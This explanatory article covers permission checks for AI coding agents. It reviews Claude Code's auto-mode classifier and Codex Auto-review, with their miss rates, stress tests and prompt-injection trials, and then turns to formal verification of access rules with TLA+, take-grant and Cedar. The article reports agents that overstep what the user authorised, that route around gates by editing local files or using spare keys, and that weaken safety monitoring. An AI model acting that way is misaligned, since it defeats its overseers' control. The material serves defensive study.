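Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent proposes deleting several from a shared server. Claude Code first applies any rules the developer or their company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the command, an "ask" rule requires the user's approval, and an "allow" rule lets it run. If no rule matches, read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder run without review. Everything else, including this deletion, goes to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a nearly identical case that the classifier should block, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the branches on their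 own machine.

A very broad allow rule would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier reviewing them. Claude Code therefore suspends rules that allow any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, while auto mode is on. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which in practice allow nearly as much. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic warns that these can still let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not expect, and offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

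When Claude Code itself requests a review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had clearly requested.

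If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

The review has two stages. First, the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would allow the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for the launch version:

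| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless actions (10,000 real actions, mostly harmless, by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed overeager actions (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed data thefts (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server.

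An explicit request from the user can clear most blocks. For example, a user who says "force-push this branch" has authorised a force-push, but one who says "clean up the repo" has not. Auto mode allowed every call that Sharma and colleagues presented with its instruction in the user's own message.

A user's request cannot override a hard denial. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and companies can add others. Hard denials are written in ordinary language, so they work only if the classifier recognises that an action matches one. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule in the organisation's managed settings, which blocks the action before the classifier is involved. A prohibition a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker than either, because Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens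 a long conversation.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action when its review produces no usable verdict.

### Testing 1,053 people on one dangerous command

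Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

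Testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Early in a session, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

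The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have approved so many harmless ones. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who had seen many prompts before it may have been less careful to begin with.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its conclusion supported a change it was about to make. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer working on a live database might read more carefully, although the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so the classifier probably does have an advantage on commands of this kind.

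However, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the reported results do not include how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts the argument about fatigue. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

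### What the production figures can show

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this difference as evidence that people scrutinise plans but approve prompts without reading them carefully. That is plausible, but the approval rate does not prove it. If only 1% of proposed commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

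Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

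These percentages cover only the sessions that the pipeline flagged, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have more seriously harmful sessions than manual approval (72 compared with 63), despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not give the actual flagging rates. Users also had to choose auto mode themselves during those months, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they did.

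In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

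### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that left unclear exactly what the agent could change. The 128 prompts covered cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. In one, the user asked the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system also contained other people's jobs with similar names, and the answer key listed which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel.

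The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected something outside the permitted set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. The simulation's records of jobs and stored objects were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited those files directly, which auto mode allows without review. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. In many real systems, editing a local file would not cancel a job on a remote cluster, so the simulation may exaggerate this problem. The simulation is more realistic for projects whose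 files configure live infrastructure. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it did review, or 70.3%.

The remaining difference comes mainly from the cases each study tested. Anthropic's study used commands that were dangerous almost regardless of context. In the stress test, cancelling one job could be correct while cancelling a job with nearly the same name was forbidden. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier was more likely to flag commands affecting many items than precise commands aimed at the wrong one. They emphasise that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately concentrated on difficult cases. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an ordinary user will suffer harm.

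Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, or 54%. These are the main estimates of how much auto mode misses:

| Test | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed |
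|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's launch test | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic's study with testers | 1,053 trials with clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 actions on ambiguous tasks | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions on the same tasks, with a newer version | 54% |

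Yang and colleagues also found that many of the classifiers' errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for certain tickets, and the rule against deleting colleagues' files would appear only in the answer key. A careful person might have asked whose files the user meant, but no reviewer could have found the answer in the material provided.

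### How Codex Auto-review compares

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature for Codex. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent, instead of the user, reviews the request. According to OpenAI, users had to turn this feature on as of May 2026.

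The sandbox greatly reduces the number of reviews. In OpenAI's illustration, based on use within the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Codex gives its reviewer more information than Claude Code gives its classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, and the reviewer can also run read-only checks. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it.

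Trębacz and colleagues reported that the April version, which used GPT-5.4, caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In the November test of the 128 ambiguous tasks, Yang and colleagues used Codex version 0.164.0, whose reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. That reviewer missed 78 of 84 forbidden actions (93%). It isn't necessarily worse than Claude Code's, because each product reviewed the actions of its own agent. Codex's agent proposed many more forbidden actions, and they may have been harder to recognise.

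Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. Yang and colleagues tested it again after adding the missing restrictions to the users' requests. In one run, the reviewer rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Under the rule that every action needs a granted capability, an action without one is not allowed, however low its risk.

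Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents' models. With the reviewers turned off, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer Auto-review after the test, which could change the results.

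### Fixed rules or a classifier's judgement?

Fixed rules like ScopeGate's give the same answer every time, regardless of planted instructions, and developers can test them thoroughly in advance. A classifier makes some errors, and these add up over many actions. If an agent proposed ten clearly dangerous commands and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one would run would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems like Auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees.

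The main argument for a classifier is that fixed rules can't express much of what people want to forbid. ScopeGate can check a payout because a payout has a destination and an amount. A shell command can do almost anything, and the same operation can be written in many ways. For example, Anthropic warns that a rule matching commands that begin with "git push" misses some ways of writing a push.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions in CLAUDE.md files and estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce only 16.6% of them. A comparison with human labels suggested that this estimate was too high. An instruction such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Permission rules do not inspect file contents, but a classifier can at least try to apply the instruction.

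Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what would improve a classifier. They added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could affect, and then resubmitted the actions recorded earlier:

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
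| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from repeated reviews of the original requests, so they differ slightly from the earlier rates. Replacing the products' classifiers with stronger models did not improve the results as much. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code missed only one of the 24 forbidden actions, but this was because the model refused all 197 second-stage reviews, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

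The extra sentence also changed what the agents proposed. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed a forbidden action.

Tool outputs became useful once the permitted scope was clear. In a separate comparison across nine models, stating the scope reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced it further, to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the classifier needs the earlier query results to determine who owns it. Withholding tool outputs, as Anthropic does, protects the classifier from planted instructions but makes ownership harder to check. Passing the classifier only specific trusted facts, such as a job's owner, might avoid the problem. Claude Code already does something similar when it checks for unsaved work itself and gives the classifier the result.

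These improvements are probably close to the best possible, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key. In real use, somebody has to know the restrictions and write them down, and they did not test incomplete or incorrect statements. A restriction precise enough to help a classifier could sometimes become a fixed rule instead. If a user may cancel only their own jobs, the job system can check who owns each job without relying on a model to infer what the user meant.

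Companies that use these products already combine both methods. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use fixed rules to forbid recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a fixed list of websites that OpenAI's own Codex agents are allowed or forbidden to contact. Auto-review can then judge requests that fixed rules do not settle.

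The review's own settings especially need fixed protection. Claude Code ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that create exceptions. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto does this by leaving auto mode and checking each call by hand. Reviewing fewer prompts may help, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

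## Antahkarana: checking the rules in every state of a small model

Software that applies fixed rules can contain mistakes, even though the rules don't get tired like a human reviewer or misjudge a command like a classifier. The four rules must hold after every sequence of grants, approvals and tool calls the system allows, but ordinary tests try only some of these sequences. The developer of Antahkarana, a runtime for AI agents, wrote a program that tries all of them in a deliberately small model of the runtime. No program can do this for every possible access control system.

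### Why no program can check every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that subject has over that object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

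A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. Many leaks are harmless because people share files on purpose. An analyst therefore first removes the trusted subjects from the table, then asks what rights the others could obtain. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting table.

Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each subject in the table represents one cell, and a right it holds over itself represents the symbol in that cell. Another right marks the machine's position and current state, and an "own" right links each cell to the next. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject. One particular right then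 leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

The result does not rule out checking a particular system. If commands cannot create anything, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take impractically long. An algorithm also exists for systems in which each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the original proof of how hard this case is wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored when looking for leaks.

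### Take-grant: a restricted model with a fast answer

The take-grant model fixes the commands in advance. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over another party can give it any right the subject holds.
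- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose a planning agent has the "take" right over a payments agent that can issue refunds. The planner can simply take the refund right. Less obviously, the payments agent can also obtain the planner's right to edit supplier records, if both cooperate:

1. The payments agent creates a shared object and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
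2. The planner takes the "grant" right over that object from the payments agent.
3. The planner grants its editing right to the object.
4. The payments agent takes the editing right from the object.

Rights can therefore flow in both directions between cooperating subjects. To find out whether an agent could ever obtain a right, an analyst only has to check whether a chain of "take" and "grant" rights connects it to somebody who has that right. Passive objects such as files add conditions to the chain, but the check remains fast. The method in Lipton and Snyder's *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977) runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, notes that the question stays this easy even when subjects can create any number of new objects.

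Take-grant has no command for waiting until a supervisor answers, so it cannot express the rule on escalations. A developer who needs that rule can instead use model checking, which means building a finite model of the particular system and having a program check the rule in every state the model can reach.

### A refund in nine states

Consider a model with one £300 refund, one single-use token and one request for a supervisor's approval. The shop's policy permits this refund only with that approval. The model allows five steps:

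- **Ask:** if the agent has not yet asked for approval, the request becomes pending.
- **Approve:** the supervisor approves a pending request.
- **Refuse:** the supervisor refuses a pending request.
- **Issue:** if there is no token yet, the shop issues one to the support agent.
- **Run:** if the request is approved and the token is live, the refund runs, the token becomes used and the log records the agent's name.

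Starting from state 1, these steps lead to nine states:

| State | Approval | Token | Refund | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not asked | None | Not run | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Pending | None | Not run | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Not asked | Live | Not run | 6 |
| 4 | Approved | None | Not run | 7 |
| 5 | Refused | None | Not run | 8 |
| 6 | Pending | Live | Not run | 7, 8 |
| 7 | Approved | Live | Not run | 9 |
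| 8 | Refused | Live | Not run | None |
| 9 | Approved | Used | Run | None |

The values in the table could combine in 24 ways, but only nine are reachable. The four rules concern executed actions, and nothing has been executed in the first eight states, so those states satisfy the rules. In state 9, the agent had a live token for the refund, the log names the agent, and the shop issued the token. The policy permitted the refund because the supervisor had approved it, and no escalation was pending or refused. All four rules therefore hold in every reachable state.

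Suppose a programmer tries to stop refunds from stalling by adding a time-out that runs the refund if the request is pending and the token is live. State 6 now leads to a tenth state, in which the refund has run while the request is still pending. That state breaks the rules on privileged permissions and unresolved escalations.

The checker examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds has the shortest possible path. Here that path is "ask, issue, time out". The programmer can follow this path, called a counterexample, to find the mistake. Tests in which the supervisor always answers would miss the mistake.

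If the "run" step checked only the token, the counterexample would have just two steps, "issue, run". The resulting state would break the rule on privileged permissions but not the one on escalations, because nobody had escalated the refund.

Engineers often write such models in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and steps, and check them with a program called TLC. With AI, this work takes much less effort. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events).

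The number of states still grows quickly. Two independent refunds would give 9 × 9 = 81 states, and ten would give about 3.5 billion. Developers therefore keep these models small and leave out most of what the real system does.

### What the Antahkarana study checked

Antahkarana is a runtime whose "control ring" issues a capability token for each action it allows. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) describes a model of how the runtime coordinates its actions. The most important invariant is that no action reaches an effector, a component that acts on the outside world, without a token from the ring. Soni's checker visited all 291 reachable states of the model and found no violation of the three invariants it tested.

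Soni also made three deliberately faulty versions of the model. The checker found a violation in each, and the shortest counterexamples were four, eight and five steps long. Exhaustive search is useful for faults like the eight-step one, because a tester would have to think of the right eight events in the right order to find it.

Soni compared the model with the runtime by replaying traces, which are records of the events in a run. The model accepted one million synthetic traces of legal behaviour and rejected one trace that Soni built by hand to bypass the control ring. The abstract of the paper's first version mistakenly gives the number of traces as the size of the state space.

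Antahkarana can also propose changes to its own policy. A change that tightens the policy may take effect automatically after passing a series of tests, while one that loosens it needs a person's approval. A fixed procedure determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, much as Progent's solver does. The format for proposals can express only changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so a proposal cannot alter the tests used to evaluate it. This applies the third rule to a system that modifies itself, since new permissions must still come from a person.

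The action-safety invariants stayed the same and passed their checks through six later releases, while the number of acceptance tests grew from 122 to 563. Soni also built separate models for new parts of the runtime:

| Part of the runtime | Invariants | Reachable states | Faulty models, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of actions | 6 | 291 | 3 |
| Memory | 4 | 273 | 4 |
| Planning and tool use by one agent | 5 | 273 | 5 |
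| Coordination of many agents | 5 | 148 | 15 |
| Self-improvement | 5 | 72 | 5 |
| Export of what the system has learned | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first row groups six numbered invariants with the original 291 states and three faulty models. Every other part has at least one faulty model per invariant, so the first row, which is the most important part, has the weakest evidence that its checks could fail. A seventh group, about when the system should decline to answer, relied on sampled tests instead of a full search.

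Passing the same check six more times is informative only if the model of the core was updated to match changes in the code, because the checker must give the same answer for an unchanged model. The releases also cover a short period. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists the first release of Antahkarana's command-line tool on 21 June, and both versions of the paper date from July.

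Soni says that the search is exhaustive for a small model of the coordination logic but does not prove anything about systems of unlimited size. The search also leaves out the learned components, including the function that scores how unusual an event is. Soni adds that past releases were observed to preserve the invariants, but that this does not prove future releases will.

### How a passing check can mislead

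The nine-state model has only one refund, so it can't contain the mistake in which a supervisor's "yes" to a £20 refund releases a £300 one. Faulty variants would not reveal this gap, because they also have only one refund. Checking a model with two refunds would find that mistake but could miss a mistake that only occurs with three refunds.

A proof by induction removes the limit. Suppose every refund has its own token and its own request for approval. No refund has run at the start, a refund runs only if its own request is approved, and no later step changes an approved request. So no refund runs without approval, however many there are. Real systems need longer proofs, and AI agents can now write some of them. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents use model checkers for quick feedback on a proposed invariant, and a separate proof system checks the final proof. Soni plans an inductive proof for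 Antahkarana, which would also cover only the model.

#### Rules that cannot fail

A checker would report that the identity rule holds in the nine-state model, but the rule cannot fail there, because there is only one agent and the "run" step always records its name. A typo can make all four rules impossible to break in the same way. If the "run" step waited for an approval status that never occurs, no refund would ever run, and the remaining eight states would all pass.

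The usual remedy is to run the checker on deliberately faulty models, since finding the planted faults shows that it can report a violation. This does not show that the correct path works. With the typing error in place, the faulty time-out would still produce its three-step counterexample, even though no approved refund could run, so the developer also has to confirm that the model can reach state 9.

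#### When the model and the code differ

Bishop calls a model "safe" if no sequence of steps can lead to a forbidden transfer, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. The nine-state model issues one token, but a bug might make the shop's code issue two. TLC would not find that bug, because TLA+ checks a model of the software, not the software itself (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026, *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*).

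A model can also be too loose. *Specula* (2026) compared ways of having AI write TLA+ models of existing system code. Agents that did not check their models closely against the code left out details and then reported violations that could not happen in the real code.

Trace replay checks that the code matches the model by feeding recorded events through the model. If the shop's log contained two "issue" events for one refund, the model would reject the second, and the developers would know that either the code or the model was wrong. Soni's build process fails when the model rejects a recorded trace, so developers have to keep the code and the model in step. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies trace validation to widely used software that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers.

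Replay covers only recorded behaviour. Antahkarana's million traces were also synthetic and legal by design, so the fact that the model accepted them mainly shows that it is not too strict. Only one hand-built bypass tested whether it was strict enough. Traces from months of real use, including failures and restarts, would be better evidence.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, work in the opposite direction, from the model to the code. They modelled five protocols for AI agents, including MCP, and checked them against 11 security principles. They found 33 violations in the models, then turned counterexamples into tests for the protocols' real software. They use a separate category for violations caused only by an unsupported assumption in the model. This method removes false alarms but can't find a bug that is in the code but not in the model.

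*Agentproof* (2026) instead extracts the model from the graph that defines an agent's workflow, so nobody has to translate the workflow by hand.

Antahkarana also has a runtime monitor for each invariant, which samples events in the live system and raises an alarm if the invariant fails. Unlike replay before a release, the monitors can catch behaviour that first appears in use. But they can miss violations because they only sample events. If an agent took 50 unauthorised actions, a monitor that checked a random 1% of actions would have about a 60% chance of missing them all. An alarm also comes too late to prevent the action that triggered it.

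#### Routes to the tool that nobody modelled

In the nine-state model, only the "run" step can move money. If the agent had a spare key to the payment service, as the agent at PocketOS had for Railway's API, every check of the model would still pass. Trace replay might not detect a payment made with that key either, because the payment would bypass the gateway that records events.

Some studies state the assumption explicitly. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a gate required a token for every high-risk call. GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call in every trial, and the gate rejected every attempt. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the gate's construction and depends on every call passing through it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also assumes the runtime can intercept every tool call, but it counts the effects of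 scripts that those calls start as a separate source of actions.

Connecting two systems can create a new attack route even if each is safe alone. Zheng and Zhang modelled a bridge between MCP and A2A, a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to each other. Instructions planted in an MCP tool's output could cause an A2A delegation to exceed its original scope. This problem did not appear in the model of either protocol alone. They found 20 violations of this kind across five combined models.

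A monitor at the payment service, rather than at the agent's gateway, can find some of these routes. The shop could compare the payment service's ledger with the tokens it has issued and investigate any refund that has no matching token. This comparison would miss effects that never reach the ledger, such as an email. Testers can also look for ways around the monitor. *Tether* (2026) pairs a policy engine with machine-checked proofs about it, then tests the surrounding sandbox by fuzzing, which means trying large numbers of generated inputs.

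#### One person's model, faults and tests

Soni designed Antahkarana, wrote its model, chose the faults and ran the tests. Someone who overlooks a route when building a system is likely to overlook it again when modelling it and planting faults. The monitors have the same weakness, because Soni also chose the invariant each one checks. Soni calls the self-graded results a fundamental limitation.

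The code and the TLA+ specification are public, so anyone can repeat the central check with one command. Repeating it would expose a misreported number, but not a route missing from the model. Soni also announced an open challenge for outside attackers and a deployment with success thresholds fixed in advance, but neither was complete when the paper appeared.

An independent reviewer could also run the specification through a different checker, since checkers have bugs. Konnov (2026) reports in *Who checks the model checkers?* that developers were still finding serious bugs in TLC and Apalache, another TLA+ checker, in early 2026. Konnov's project automatically generates specifications, runs them through both checkers and compares the results. If two checkers agreed on Antahkarana's specification, an error in the search would be unlikely, but they would still have checked only the model that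 Soni wrote.

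## Cedar and FAVA: asking a solver whether a policy can be broken

Soni's checker could visit every state because Antahkarana's model had only 291 of them. A refund policy must handle far more cases than a program could try one by one, since the amount alone can take about 18 billion billion values in a typical system. An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, instead treats the request as a set of unknowns and works out whether any values could break a stated property.

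### Two permits, one forbid and an overlooked request

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing authorisation policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with a single rule. Users may view or comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPG file that is not private. To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules:

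- Permit the request if the user owns the photo.
- Permit the request if the filename ends in ".png" or ".jpg".
- Forbid the request if the photo is private.

Let *O* mean that the user owns the photo, *I* that the filename has one of those endings, and *P* that the photo is private. Cedar allows a request when at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, so the two policies become these formulas (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not"):

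- Old policy: *O* ∨ (*I* ∧ ¬*P*)
- New policy: (*O* ∨ *I*) ∧ ¬*P*

To check whether anyone has lost access, the developer asks the solver for a request that satisfies the old formula but not the new one. If the photo is public, both formulas reduce to *O* ∨ *I*, so they agree. If it is private, the new formula is always false, while the old one is true for the owner. The solver therefore returns a request from an owner to see their own private photo.

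| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, public photo | Allow | Allow |
| Stranger, public PNG | Allow | Allow |
| Stranger, private PNG | Deny | Deny |
| Owner, private photo | Allow | Deny |

A developer who tested only the first three requests would have missed the mistake. The opposite search, for a request that only the new policy allows, finds nothing, so AWS's tool labels the new policy "Less Permissive". Dropping the forbid rule and adding "unless the photo is private" to the second permit fixes the mistake. The new formula then matches the old one, so neither search finds a request.

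The same method works without an older policy. To check that the shop's agent can never refund more than £200 without approval, the solver searches for an unapproved refund request above £200 that the policy allows.

If the solver finds no such request, the policy has the stated property. The software might still not enforce the policy, and the property might not be what people wanted. For example, AWS says the original photo rule covers JPEG files, but the rule accepts only names ending in ".jpg" or ".png". The solver correctly proves that the repaired policy is equivalent to the original, and both deny a stranger access to a public photo called "beach.jpeg".

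### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. As in VeriWeave, prohibitions override permissions, so the order of the rules does not matter. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they restricted the language so that a solver could analyse it. A policy has no general loops, cannot change data, and can multiply a number only by a constant. With these limits, software can translate any policy that passes Cedar's type checks into a formula that a solver can, in principle, always decide. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

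Groups were the hardest part to translate. A Cedar rule can apply to everyone in a team, and teams can belong to other teams, but no team can contain itself, even indirectly. Without this restriction, a solver might report a false problem in which team A belongs to team B and team B to team A. Stating the restriction for all possible teams would take the formula outside the class that solvers can always decide, so the solver might never finish. Cutler and colleagues instead state it only for the users, teams and objects that the policy's expressions refer to, and show that this is enough.

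Cedar's analysis covers single requests under a fixed policy, not the sequences of changes by which somebody might gain access, so it does not contradict Harrison and colleagues' proof that no program can find every leak. In Cutler and colleagues' example of a to-do list application, a user shares a list with the interns' team, and an intern can then read it although no policy has changed. A Cedar policy also does not record earlier events. For the rule on unresolved escalations, the shop's software would have to supply whether a supervisor had approved the refund, and the solver would use that information without checking it.

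Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. This is safe for a permit rule, because ignoring it can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a prohibition. Cedar's validator catches the most likely causes of errors, such as a misspelt field name, but does not rule out arithmetic overflow, in which a result is too large for Cedar to represent. Suppose one rule permits refunds and another forbids any refund whose amount plus fee exceeds 500. An enormous amount could make the addition overflow, and Cedar would then skip the forbid rule and allow the refund. ScopeGate's early prototype failed in a similar way when the amount was NaN ("not a number"). The solver's formulas represent Cedar's errors, so a search for an allowed refund above 500 would find the overflow case.

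### Proving the model and testing the code

A correct policy gives no protection if the engine that evaluates it has a bug. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote the engine twice, as a readable model of 1,673 lines in Lean and as 15,693 lines of production code in Rust. AWS used Lean to prove that the model denies by default, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. AWS found four bugs in the validator while working on the model and its proofs.

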